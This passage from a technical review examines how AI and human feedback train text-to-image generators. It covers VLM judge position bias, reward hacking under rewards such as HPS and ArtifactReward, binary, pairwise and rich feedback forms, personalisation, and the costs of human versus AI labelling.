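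The generated rubric narrowed Gemini's gap only from 30.2 to 27.8 points. Adding examples of human choices narrowed it to 8.9, though these examples came from the training portion of the same benchmark.

The bias also affects choices among more than two images. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model chose the first of three or four images 44.8% of the time, compared with the 27.8% expected if position had no effect. Reordering the images changed its choice on 54.0% of prompts. In a separate test that replaced the labels A to D with arbitrary codes, the model still chose the first image 51.8% of the time.

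Smaller open models can do worse on specialised material. *TASTE* (2026) compared the judgments of six such models with those of professional designers on AI-generated graphic design. Depending on the model, position alone determined 44% to 87% of verdicts, and accuracy was only 51% to 54%.

How much a judge's preference for the first image harms training depends on how the program orders the images. If the order is random, the preference acts like random label noise, which weakens the signal but doesn't push the generator towards any particular style. In an evaluation that always puts the new model's image first, the same preference would make the new model look better than it is.

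The evidence on counting is less direct. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) warn that reward models trained only to rank images can rely on local visual patterns when they need to check numerical relations. Training results from Liu and colleagues are consistent with this kind of weakness in the scores a VLM gives on request. Fine-tuning Z-Image on such scores raised its GenEval counting result from 0.75 to 0.79, while PromptEcho raised it to 0.85 with the same VLM. On object position, the requested scores brought no improvement, while PromptEcho raised the result from 0.41 to 0.52. The VLM evidently had useful information about number and position that its explicit scores did not reflect, but these results don't show how often it miscounts.

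### From a small bias to a changed generator

Reward hacking can begin with a judge that is mostly right. Suppose the judge scores each image by adding its true quality to 0.3 times its glossiness, and that quality and glossiness vary independently among a generator's images, each following a bell curve. For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images and training favours the one with the highest score. The table shows how far that image lies above the generator's average, as a mean over many prompts.

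| Stage of training | Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of gloss | Quality of top image | Gloss of top image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.87 | +0.56 |
| Late | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.06 | +1.85 |

Early in training, the judge mostly selects better pictures, and the slight increase in gloss hardly matters. Once nearly all the images are good, they differ little in quality, so gloss decides which one wins, even though the judge's bias toward it is no larger than before.

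Each update makes the typical image glossier, and the next batch starts from there. People eventually begin to dislike the gloss, but the judge's bonus for it keeps growing. Methods that divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, such as Flow-GRPO, speed this up because they give small score differences late in training the same weight as large ones early on.

### Reward hacking under four kinds of reward

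In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and tracked eight scores during training. Janus-Pro builds an image token by token instead of removing noise, so the results apply only indirectly to diffusion models.

The researchers used four rewards: version 2 of HPS; Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects; ORM, a fine-tuned VLM that judges whether the picture matches the prompt; and a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, but scores in the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

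Training usually improved the targeted reward and closely related scores but lowered others. Training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score but made images match their prompts less well. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM improved that match but lowered scores for aesthetics, human preference and technical quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not improve consistently under any of the rewards.

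The images showed matching changes. HPS led to bright, oversaturated colours, and the two prompt-matching rewards led to simple scenes with the object in the centre. All four rewards also led to structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

To find out why the rewards allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one free of such faults and one that people had marked as having them.

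| Score | Sound image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| MANIQA (technical quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| DeQA (technical quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA gave the higher score to the faulty image more often than chance would explain. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score, as expected, since a deformed bird still counts as a bird.

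The researchers' remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of the answer "no" as the reward. A program improves the prompt by rewriting it based on examples the model got wrong and keeping the most accurate versions. This took only about 200 labelled examples. If any of them also appear among the 202 test pairs, the 80% accuracy in the table is too high.

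The researchers then added ArtifactReward to each of the other rewards and tested the trained models on WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o to rate images. These are some of the results for the one-billion- and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
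| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

On the larger model, HPS training raised the aesthetic rating and lowered realism, as expected from a judge that scores striking colours highly. On the smaller model, HPS training raised realism too, so either the harm was limited or GPT-4o failed to detect it. ArtifactReward improved realism in every case but lost some of the gain in aesthetics.

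GPT-4o is a questionable judge of text-to-image outputs, since it agreed with people on only 60.3% of the pairs tested by Hu and colleagues. In the supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026), WISE prompts gave the lowest agreement of any prompt source, between 47% and 66% across judges. The second benchmark that Hong and colleagues used also relies on AI judges, so ArtifactReward still needs support from human comparisons.

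### Uniform styles and lost detail

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar damage in models trained on preference rewards, which often fall back on a few styles, colours and visual templates. Training on GenEval alone produced images with the correct objects but often no background. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that HPS v2.1 scores can rise while other rewards and visible image quality fall.

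*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) divides the damage into semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, and diversity collapse, in which images become too alike. The researchers measure diversity as the average visual distance between pairs of generated images. If this distance shrinks while the reward rises, the generator is probably converging on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures.

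Chen and colleagues compared preference scores with measures of style and fine texture. They estimated texture from how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Methods that train on pairs often made images smoother or reduced their texture. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training with a reward model achieved higher preference scores but made styles more uniform.

Preference scores can hide this damage because each image is scored separately. If every portrait has the same golden light, each may deserve a high score, and the repetition is visible only when someone looks at many portraits together.

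### Testing a model with its own training score

If a generator has trained on PickScore, a higher PickScore shows that the optimisation worked, but not whether people would prefer the new images, because the score rises both when images improve and when the generator exploits PickScore's biases. Chen and colleagues selected training pairs with PickScore and then reported PickScore, which raises the same problem in a milder form.

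Using a different score fitted to the same data isn't enough either. HPSv3, which was trained on data from HPDv3, agreed with people on 76.9% of that dataset's test pairs but only 60.2% of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement fell by only 1.5 percentage points between the two. Part of HPSv3's accuracy is evidently specific to the pictures and annotators of its own dataset, so it could overrate a generator trained on the same dataset.

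A sound automatic test therefore needs a judge that was not used to train the generator or select its data, preferably one with a different design and training data. Liu and colleagues partly met this standard by using Gemini 3 Flash to evaluate a generator trained with a Qwen judge, but the test captions still came from the Qwen model that had supplied the rewards. They also swapped the images at random half the time.

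Judging every pair in both orders is safer than swapping at random. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) accepts a winner if both verdicts agree or if one of them is a tie, and records a tie if the verdicts contradict each other. A stricter rule accepts a winner only if both verdicts agree, which leaves fewer usable pairs.

Held-out judges can still share a blind spot, as the results on structural faults show, so the final test should use new prompts and human raters who don't know which model made each image. The raters should see several images from each model together, because a single pair can't reveal that one model always uses the same style.

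### How far the remedies help

Averaging several judges helps if their biases differ. With five judges whose biases are independent and equal in size, the average's bias is typically about 55% smaller than a single judge's. Averaging doesn't help with a fault that all five miss. Hong and colleagues' results fit both cases. By GPT-4o's ratings, adding Grounding DINO to HPS reversed the loss of realism on the larger model, but the combined reward still produced oversaturated colours and structural faults.

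A KL penalty limits how far the generator can move from the reference model, whether or not the movement improves the images. In the example with quality and gloss, if both start with a standard deviation of 1, the exact solution to the penalised objective raises average quality by $1/\beta$ and average gloss by $0.3/\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ halves both gains, so their ratio stays the same. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) object that the penalty also slows learning and discourages exploration, because the reference model is usually far from ideal. Their method adapts the penalty and increases the reward for good images that differ from the others. They report less reward hacking on held-out scores without the usual loss of efficiency.

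Early stopping works only if developers can tell when the images begin to deteriorate. The training score may keep rising after that point, so they need another check, such as a held-out judge or a regular look at samples. If they use a held-out judge to choose the stopping point, it is no longer fully independent, and they need a different one for the final test. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* also reports that reward hacking can appear very early with rewards such as GenEval, which may leave little improvement to keep.

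ArtifactReward could help where general rewards had failed because it detects artifacts directly. But a generator can exploit this detector too. The detector scored the faulty image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a generator trained against it for long enough may learn to produce the faults it misses.

Another approach makes the reward model less sensitive to tiny changes in the image. When training backpropagates the score into the generator, it can find slight changes that sharply raise the score without improving the picture. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* smooths the reward with respect to both the image and the reward model's weights, and reports that smoothing both works best. Smoothing should help less with a broad preference, such as one for saturated colors, because it doesn't depend on tiny changes. *PAST* (2026) adds rewards during the intermediate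 denoising steps, but it supports its claim about reward hacking with example images and describes the general problem as unresolved.

Fresh human labels address the cause most directly. If people judge images from the current generator, they can mark down the saturation or extra limbs that the reward model has been rewarding, and developers can refit the reward model before training continues. ArtifactReward, built from about 200 examples, suggests that even a small set can help if it focuses on a known fault. It is unclear how often developers would need new labels during a long training run, since each refitted reward model will have its own weaknesses.

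### Fixed labels and judges queried during training

An AI judge can label a fixed set of images before training or score new ones throughout. Syn-Pic and the Lens run took these two approaches, respectively, with about the same number of images. The four generators behind Syn-Pic made their images without any feedback from the judges, whereas most of the Lens images came from a model that the judge's earlier scores had changed.

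Training on a fixed set of labels can exploit only the biases that appear in those labels. If the judges favoured saturated images, the generator will learn to produce them. Querying a judge during training also lets the generator generate increasingly strange images and learn which ones score highest.

Fixed labels reduce the risk but don't remove it, even when people supplied them. The loss still pushes the model toward whatever separates preferred images from rejected ones, sometimes worsening qualities that the labels don't reflect. That may be why Diffusion-DPO lowered the technical quality of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images in tests by Chen and colleagues.

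These studies don't measure the difference in risk between fixed labels and a judge queried during training, because they used different generators, rewards and lengths of training. A fair comparison would use one judge and one generator, with the same number of scored images in each condition. One clear practical advantage of fixed labels is that people can check a sample of them before training starts. With a queried judge, people have to keep checking throughout training, because the images it is most likely to misjudge don't exist at the beginning.

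## What each signal can teach about what the user wants

Suppose a parent types "two green dogs on a table" to make a poster for a small child's bedroom. The prompt states only part of what the parent wants. A second part is what most people find good in any picture, such as the right number of legs and a pleasing layout. The third part depends on the person and the purpose. The parent probably wants friendly-looking dogs and shapes bold enough to see from across the room, but the prompt mentions neither. A designer who typed the same words for a horror film would want something else.

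### Four judgments of the same pictures

Imagine that the generator makes four pictures for this prompt:

- A: two green dogs on a table, photorealistic and baring their teeth
- B: two friendly green cartoon dogs on a table, one with a fifth leg
- C: three friendly green cartoon dogs on a table, drawn without faults
- D: one brown dog beside a table, out of focus

The table gives one judgment of each form and what a developer still wouldn't know after receiving it.

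| Form of the judgment | Result | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Binary label | B is bad | Whether the fifth leg, the cartoon style or something else was the problem |
| Pairwise preference | A loses to C | Whether either picture is good enough, and why the parent chose the one with the wrong number of dogs |
| Ranking | C, B, A, D | The reasons for the order, and where the acceptable pictures end |
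| Rubric answers | A has two dogs, both green, on a table | That the bared teeth make it unsuitable for a small child |

The parent chose C because the dogs look friendly, but a generator trained only on that comparison might just as easily learn to draw three dogs when the prompt asks for two.

More labels can reveal some of the reasons behind users' preferences. Over thousands of prompts, the number of objects and the style vary separately, so a reward model can learn that people usually prefer the right number. It can learn other reasons that most users share in the same way. Reasons that depend on the image's purpose tend to cancel out. For example, a friendly face improves a child's poster but spoils a horror scene, and if the data don't record the purpose, the model learns an average of the two.

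With a rubric, a single image is enough to judge each requirement in the prompt separately, but the rubric covers personal preferences only if someone writes them down.

### The question put to the judge

What raters are asked matters as much as the form of their answer. Lee and colleagues' labels covered only how well an image matched the prompt, so they did not penalize poor image quality. In the example, raters judging only the match would mark A as good.

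A broad question has a different weakness, because it leaves each judge to decide how much each quality counts. Li and colleagues asked judges in their user study, "Which image do you prefer given the associated text?" The instructions suggested considering detail, art quality, aesthetics, the match to the prompt and the absence of distortions, then choosing the image that seemed better overall.

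Suppose a judge gives A 1.0 for matching the prompt and 0.4 for appeal, and gives C 0.5 and 0.8. If $w$ is the weight on the match and $1-w$ the weight on appeal, A wins when

$$w + 0.4(1-w) > 0.5w + 0.8(1-w)$$

which means $w > 0.44$. The choice of C therefore shows only that this judge's weight was below 0.44. A developer who asked about the match and the appeal separately would learn both differences, though not which one matters more to the judge. Asking all three questions gives the fullest answer.

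### Human Feedback Inversion: a boundary or a degree

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, collected different types of feedback for different kinds of unwanted content they wanted to remove from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Annotators gave yes-or-no labels for nudity, because clear guidelines were possible, and ranked images for bleeding and an artist's style, because these are matters of degree. The labels record how strongly a concept is present, not which image people like.

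The method, Human Feedback Inversion (HFI), has four steps:

1. The original model generates images from simple prompts that name the concept.
2. People label or rank some of them, and a small reward model learns to score the rest. It uses squared error for the binary labels and the Bradley–Terry loss for the rankings.
3. The 50 highest-scoring images serve to fit a soft token, $v^*$, which is a learned vector that takes the place of a word in the prompt.
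4. Fine-tuning teaches the generator to ignore that token.

For the last step, Kim and colleagues minimise

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, v^*) - \mathrm{sg}\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big) \rVert^2$$

The first term is the noise prediction with the token, and the second is the prediction with no prompt. The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means training treats the second term as a fixed target.

The token can replace the concept's name in this and other removal methods. The table compares the two by image counts from automatic classifiers.

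| Images counted | Original model | Removal by name | Removal by HFI token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, on prompts likely to produce nudity | 74.2% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Inappropriate, on prompts likely to produce shocking images | 65.8% | 30.8% | 23.4% |
| Recognisably in Van Gogh's style | 95.9% | 20.6% | 9.5% |
| Photographic, although the prompt asks for a Van Gogh painting | 2.9% | 25.5% | 5.1% |

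The last two rows show that removing "Vincent van Gogh" by name also removed much of the model's tendency to produce paintings, so a quarter of the pictures looked like photographs. The token separated his style from painting in general much better.

Human feedback accounts for only part of the token's advantage over the concept's name. When Kim and colleagues fitted tokens to generated images without human feedback, the share of images recognised as the artist's work rose by 3.2% and the share of unsafe images by 1.74%. If these are percentage points for the same fine-tuning method, the human labels account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points by which the token beat the word "nudity", and only about 3 of the 11 points for the three artists. The rest would come from describing the concept with pictures instead of a name.

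The token didn't help every removal method. With one that edits the layers linking text to image, it raised the share of pictures recognised as the work of the painter Leonid Afremov from 44.7% to 92.5%. Kim and colleagues didn't collect both binary labels and rankings for the same concept, so their results don't show how much the choice of form mattered. The choice did keep the labelling work small. Five people gave 650 yes-or-no responses about nudity within three hours, and 15 people gave 40 rankings of ten images for each artist. Guidelines improved agreement on nudity, which reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50.

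### RichHF-18K: where the fault is and which word it concerns

A judge can also point out what is wrong with an image. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* describes RichHF-18K, a dataset for which annotators reviewed about 18,000 Pick-a-Pic images. They clicked on regions that were implausible or didn't match the prompt, then marked the words in the prompt that the image misrepresented. They also scored each image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

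For picture B, an annotator would click on the fifth leg and give a low score for plausibility but a high one for the match. For picture C, they would click on the extra dog and mark the word "two". Each click covers a disc whose radius is one-twentieth of the image's height, and averaging three annotators' discs produces a heatmap of faults.

Missing objects are harder to mark. If the prompt asks for two dogs and the picture contains only one, annotators have no obvious place to click for the other. The researchers suspect that this ambiguity made the mismatch heatmaps noisy. Their model, trained to predict the annotations, found only about a third of the misrepresented prompt words in new images.

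The scores show what a general preference question misses. The table gives the correlation between each automatic score and the annotators' ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. The last row is for ImageDoctor, a later model.

| Automatic score | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Match to prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.010 | 0.131 | 0.346 | 0.202 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on RichHF-18K | 0.390 | 0.357 | 0.398 | 0.353 |
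| RichHF-18K model | 0.693 | 0.600 | 0.474 | 0.580 |
| ImageDoctor | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.808 | 0.745 |

PickScore, also a fine-tuned CLIP model, has almost no correlation with plausibility. The comparison is somewhat unfair because PickScore learned only to compare images for the same prompt, while these correlations include images from different prompts. But the gap on plausibility is so large that the question annotators were asked probably explains much of it.

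Another explanation is that users often had to choose between two flawed images. The researchers found that only about 10% of Pick-a-Pic images were free of implausible details. If these flaws occurred independently, both images would be flawed in about 81% of pairs.

To test whether the scores could improve a generator, the researchers used Muse, which fills in masked parts of an image instead of removing noise. They generated eight images with Muse for each of 12,564 prompts, then fine-tuned it on the top image for each prompt if its predicted plausibility exceeded a threshold. Six people compared images from the original and fine-tuned models on 100 new prompts. They rated the fine-tuned model's image more plausible 51.8% of the time, less plausible 16.8% of the time, and about the same otherwise.

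This is good evidence that asking about plausibility can improve it. But the judges weren't asked about anything else, and the experiment had no comparison model fine-tuned on overall scores. The researchers used the heatmaps to find faulty regions that Muse could redraw after generation, not for fine-tuning.

### Rich Preference Optimization: critiques turned into pairs

In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Generative Models via Rich Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) get their explanations from AI models. The vision-language model LLaVA-Critic writes a critique of how an image fails to match its prompt. A second model turns the critique into two or three short editing instructions. For picture C, one might be "remove the dog on the left". ControlNet, an add-on that lets a diffusion model follow an existing image, then makes the edit while keeping most of the picture the same.

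A reward model then ranks the two versions, since edits can fail. About 60% of edits scored higher than the originals on ImageReward. Diffusion-DPO trains the generator on each original and its edit as a pair, without the critique. The benefit must therefore come from the pair, whose images should differ mainly in the fault the critic identified.

The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

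| Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human-labelled | 20.66 | 0.278 | 6.044 | 0.2650 |
| 200,000 human-labelled | 20.74 | 0.364 | 6.088 | 0.2657 |
| 100,000 human-labelled and 100,000 edited | 20.75 | 0.440 | 6.113 | 0.2663 |

Adding edited pairs worked at least as well as adding the same number of human-labelled pairs. The clearest gain was on ImageReward, which was probably also used to rank the edited pairs, and the other differences were tiny. On SDXL, the edited pairs raised ImageReward from 0.918 to 0.935 but slightly lowered PickScore, and Zhao and colleagues saw no general improvement in visual quality. They didn't ask people to compare the images.

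An AI critic sees only the prompt and the image. If the prompt asks for two dogs, the critic can flag a third, but it has no basis for flagging bared teeth unless it is told that the picture is for a child.

### ImageDoctor: a reward for each part of the picture

*ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a vision-language model on RichHF-18K to produce the same four scores and two heatmaps. The model first draws boxes around suspected faults, then writes out its reasoning, and finally gives its scores. As the table of correlations shows, it improved most on the earlier model in judging how well an image matches the prompt. It improved very little in locating the mismatch, where the correlation with the annotators' heatmaps rose from 0.212 to 0.225.

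Unlike the RichHF-18K researchers, Guo and colleagues also use the heatmaps to train a generator. Flow-GRPO gives every pixel of an image the same advantage. Their version, DenseFlow-GRPO, adds a reward for each location $(h, w)$ to the reward for the whole image:

$$R_D(h, w) = R + R_P(h, w)$$

The program then calculates a separate advantage for each location by comparing it with the same location in the group's other images. If picture B scores well overall, training can encourage most of it while discouraging the region with the fifth leg. But the dogs may stand in different places in different images, so the formula may compare a leg in one picture with bare wall in another.

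Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards.

| Reward used in training | ImageReward | CLIP score | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| RichHF-18K model, scores only | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
| ImageDoctor, scores only | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor, scores and heatmaps | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

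The heatmaps improved all three results, but on ImageReward they added only 0.07, compared with 0.21 from the scores alone. The RichHF-18K model did worse than PickScore on two of the three measures, even though it was trained on more detailed feedback. These tests are all automatic, and none directly measures the local faults that the heatmaps should remove.

### When an overall score did better

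*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detailed feedback makes a better reward model and found no improvement in the first experiment. The experiment used about 5,000 images made from more than 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated their satisfaction with each image from 1 to 4, and the overall score was the average rating.

One reward model predicted the overall score directly. The others first predicted a set of attributes, then combined them in a weighted sum to predict the same score. The fullest version used 12 attributes. Eight described the image, such as whether it was distorted, bright, chaotic or funny, and four described how well it matched the objects, adjectives, actions and relations in the prompt. AI models supplied all the attribute labels.

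The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the attribute-based model when both had the same number of training images. Its lead was larger when both had the same budget, because Collins and colleagues assumed that each attribute label cost as much as an overall score. Adding the prompt attributes to the image attributes improved the attribute-based model's predictions, but the direct model's were still better.

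The direct model's advantage in predicting ratings didn't carry over to choosing images. When people compared images that each reward model had selected, they preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the 12-attribute model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure the remaining 49.5%. They were unsure even more often about some single attributes, such as which image was more disturbing (83.2%) or funnier (98.6%).

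Collins and colleagues suggest several reasons for the first result. The AI-made attributes may not match what people see, or they may be the wrong attributes. A weighted sum may also be too simple, since those 12 numbers are the only information the model has about an image.

In a second experiment, the researchers chose which attributes would matter. They classified each image as good or bad using a rule based on whether the AI model had labelled it photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on those three attributes now beat the direct one. Adding the other five made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when the model was trained only on attributes outside the rule.

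Detailed feedback can therefore help if the developer asks about the right things. The second experiment was designed to meet this condition, but no one has a list of the right things to ask about for human preferences. The first experiment is also weak evidence against detailed feedback from people, because its attribute labels didn't come from people. A fair test would collect both kinds of label from the same annotators.

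### The purpose behind a rating

Each rater whose scores Collins and colleagues used had a purpose in mind, either a phone background, a graphic T-shirt or a slide presentation. The researchers averaged the ratings over all three purposes. A picture that scored 4 for a T-shirt and 1 for a slide would average 2.5 across those two, the same as a picture that was mediocre for both. The researchers acknowledge that averaging may have hurt the results and that modelling the full spread of ratings might work better.

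In principle, a simple way to keep the purposes separate would be to give the reward model the purpose as an input, along with the prompt and the image. The parent's rating of picture A could then lower the reward for bared teeth on children's posters but not in horror scenes. This would require data that record a purpose, and the web users who supplied Pick-a-Pic's preferences weren't asked for one.

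### One person's taste

Li and colleagues suggest that likes and dislikes could adapt a generator to a single user, and they test this in their appendix with two simulated users. For the first, who likes red, they strengthened the red in Pick-a-Pic images, labelled the altered copies desirable and the originals undesirable, and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-KTO. The model's pictures became redder, but their content changed little. The second user likes any image that the aesthetic predictor scores at 7 or higher, and the model trained for this user learned to add detail, colour and texture.

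The loss can evidently learn an arbitrary preference from binary labels, but learning a real person's preferences is harder. The simulated users never contradicted themselves and could label as many images as the researchers wanted, whereas someone using an app might leave a few dozen likes. A developer would also have to train and store separate weights for every user.

More recent methods try to work from less feedback. *Personalize at Test Time* builds a small reward model from a user's past feedback when that user requests an image. It reports a 63.0% win rate against the same generator without personalisation. This moderate gain is consistent with most users sharing many of the same preferences.

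*Premier* (2026) represents each user's taste as a learned vector that adjusts how the generator responds to each word of the prompt. It found that training with the ordinary diffusion loss alone made different users' images look alike, because the added network relied on the prompt rather than the user's vector. It also reports that large multimodal models tend to miss fine distinctions when they summarise a long history of choices.

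Other systems don't change the generator's weights. *Draw Your Mind* (2025) changes the encoded prompt that guides generation, so it works with several existing generators without further fine-tuning. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) collects a dataset of individual preferences and uses it to rewrite prompts. It also describes an earlier system, ViPer, in which users comment once on a set of reference images. Their comments give reasons for their preferences, unlike a history of likes, and a language model extracts the visual qualities they mention.

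A user's history still describes their taste better than the purpose of a particular picture. If the parent usually makes moody landscapes, their past choices could make the dogs too moody for a child's poster. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that edits pictures to suit a user's earlier likes and dislikes, and also accepts an instruction for the current edit, such as an ice or lava theme. One of its example users, labelled "Imaginative Child", likes unicorns, rainbows and bright colours. These examples only illustrate the method and don't measure how well it works, but combining the two signals makes sense because the parent can rely on past feedback to convey their taste and say in a few words that the poster is for a child.

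## What each signal costs and how they compare on the same data

A developer using feedback has to pay to generate images, have them judged, train on the judgments, and collect new judgments when generators improve. How much each step costs depends mainly on whether people or AI models judge the images.

### A $50,000 dataset and a $200 one

Karthik and colleagues put the cost of Pick-a-Pic's second release at nearly $50,000 and the cost of their own Syn-Pic at about $200.

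| Item | Pick-a-Pic, second release | Syn-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 58,000 | 58,000 |
| Images | 1,025,015 | 232,000 |
| Generating the images | Not counted | $185.60 |
| Labelling | $47,950 | Under $20 |
| Total | $47,950 | Under $205.60 |

The larger total is an estimate of what it would cost to buy as many judgments as Pick-a-Pic collected from users who chose between images while making pictures for themselves. Karthik and colleagues multiplied 959,000 judgments by 5 cents, citing Otani and colleagues' 2023 guidelines for human evaluation. Excluding ties, the same total works out to 5.6 cents a pair.

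At $15 an hour, five cents pays for only 12 seconds of an annotator's time, which may be enough to choose between two simple pictures but not to check them against a long prompt. Asking three people about each pair would triple the cost.

The $200 total excludes the cost of the human labels used to train four of Syn-Pic's five scoring models. At 5 cents each, the 583,747 judgments used for PickScore alone would cost about $29,000. But PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 have open licences, so developers can use them without paying for those labels again.

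The two datasets also differ in size. Syn-Pic has four images per prompt, which makes 348,000 pairs. Having people judge all of them would cost $17,400 at the same rate, at least 870 times as much as using the reward models. Images made up about 90% of Syn-Pic's cost. At Syn-Pic's price per image, Pick-a-Pic's million images would add about $820 to Pick-a-Pic's total.

### The price of a VLM judge

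Karthik and colleagues estimate that just processing every Syn-Pic image with GPT-4o would cost over $450, or about 0.2 cents per image. Comparing images in pairs would cost more because each image appears in three pairs. Processing both images for all 348,000 pairs would cost about $1,350, and repeating each comparison with the two images swapped would double that.

At the same rate, an AI judge would cost about $400 for the 207,000 images in the Lens training run, while people paid 5 cents an image would cost more than $10,000. These rough figures use 2024 prices and exclude the cost of long rubrics and written reasoning. An open VLM has no fee per image, but it needs computing time.

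### How long people take

Few measured annotation times are available, so it is hard to compare how much annotator time different forms of human feedback take. For Human Feedback Inversion, five people gave 650 yes-or-no responses within three hours, so each response took at most about 83 seconds of one person's time on average, and probably much less.

The two months of annotation for ImageReward included ratings and defect checks as well as rankings, so they don't show how long ranking alone takes. Marking up an image, as annotators did for RichHF-18K, should take longer than giving a simple verdict.

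A ranking of four images contains at most 4.6 bits of information, and a choice between two images contains at most one bit. If a ranking takes more than 4.6 times as long as a choice, annotators could give more information in the same time by making separate choices.

Li and colleagues argue that pairwise data is expensive and slow to collect. That is a good reason to use existing likes, but it's less clear that paying raters for new yes-or-no judgments would be cheaper than paying them for comparisons. A rater looks at one image instead of two, but may use the time saved to decide whether a mediocre picture is good enough.

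### Training, testing and renewal

Training costs less than human labelling but can cost more than AI labelling. Karthik and colleagues used 10 days of one A100 graphics processor's time to make and label Syn-Pic. Their $205.60 total implies a price of about 86 cents an hour. The training costs in the table are based on this rate.

| Training | Generator | A100 days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
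| RankDPO on Syn-Pic | SDXL | 6 | $120 |
| Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic | SDXL | 30 | $620 |
| Earlier methods that optimise a reward model's score | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64–95 | $1,300–$2,000 |

Testing the result with people can cost more than either. For their main comparison with SDXL, Wallace and colleagues used 4,832 prompts, with three questions per prompt and five responses per question. At 5 cents each, those 72,480 judgments would cost about $3,600, many times the price of Syn-Pic.

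Labels also lose value as generators improve. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic's winning images, the fine-tuned model beat the original 55.5% of the time. The same images were not good enough for SDXL to imitate, but it could still learn from the comparisons.

One way to renew a dataset is to label the generator's own images. Wallace and colleagues tried this with Dreamlike, using only the Pick-a-Pic pairs in which Dreamlike had made both images, about 15% of the dataset. The model improved only slightly, perhaps because this subset was small.

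Karthik and colleagues built a version of Syn-Pic from SDXL images alone. Training SDXL on it with RankDPO raised the DSG score for prompt alignment from 74.65 to 78.40, close to the 79.26 reached with images from four generators. Visual quality on Q-Align rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.81 for the four-generator version. Images from other models seem to help appearance more than prompt alignment.

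Collecting a new human-labeled dataset to replace Pick-a-Pic would cost about $48,000 for each new generation of models, while another AI-labeled Syn-Pic would cost about $200. The cheaper option works only as long as the AI judges can assess the new images. HPSv3, for example, was much less accurate on image pairs from recent generators than on its own dataset, though the recent pairs were also harder. Someone will eventually have to collect new human labels for the judges, but many developers can share them.

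Labels for what an image contains should last longer than labels for how good it is. A correct label saying that a picture contains three dogs stays correct, but people may stop calling an image "good" once they're used to better ones.

### Diffusion-KTO against Diffusion-DPO

The best-known comparison of binary and pairwise feedback is between Diffusion-KTO and Diffusion-DPO, both trained from Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Li and colleagues' study, which collected 300 responses on 100 prompts, people preferred Diffusion-KTO's images to Diffusion-DPO's 69% of the time. The margin of error is about 5 percentage points if all 300 responses were for this comparison, or about 9 if they were divided among the three models Diffusion-KTO was compared with, so people clearly preferred Diffusion-KTO in either case.

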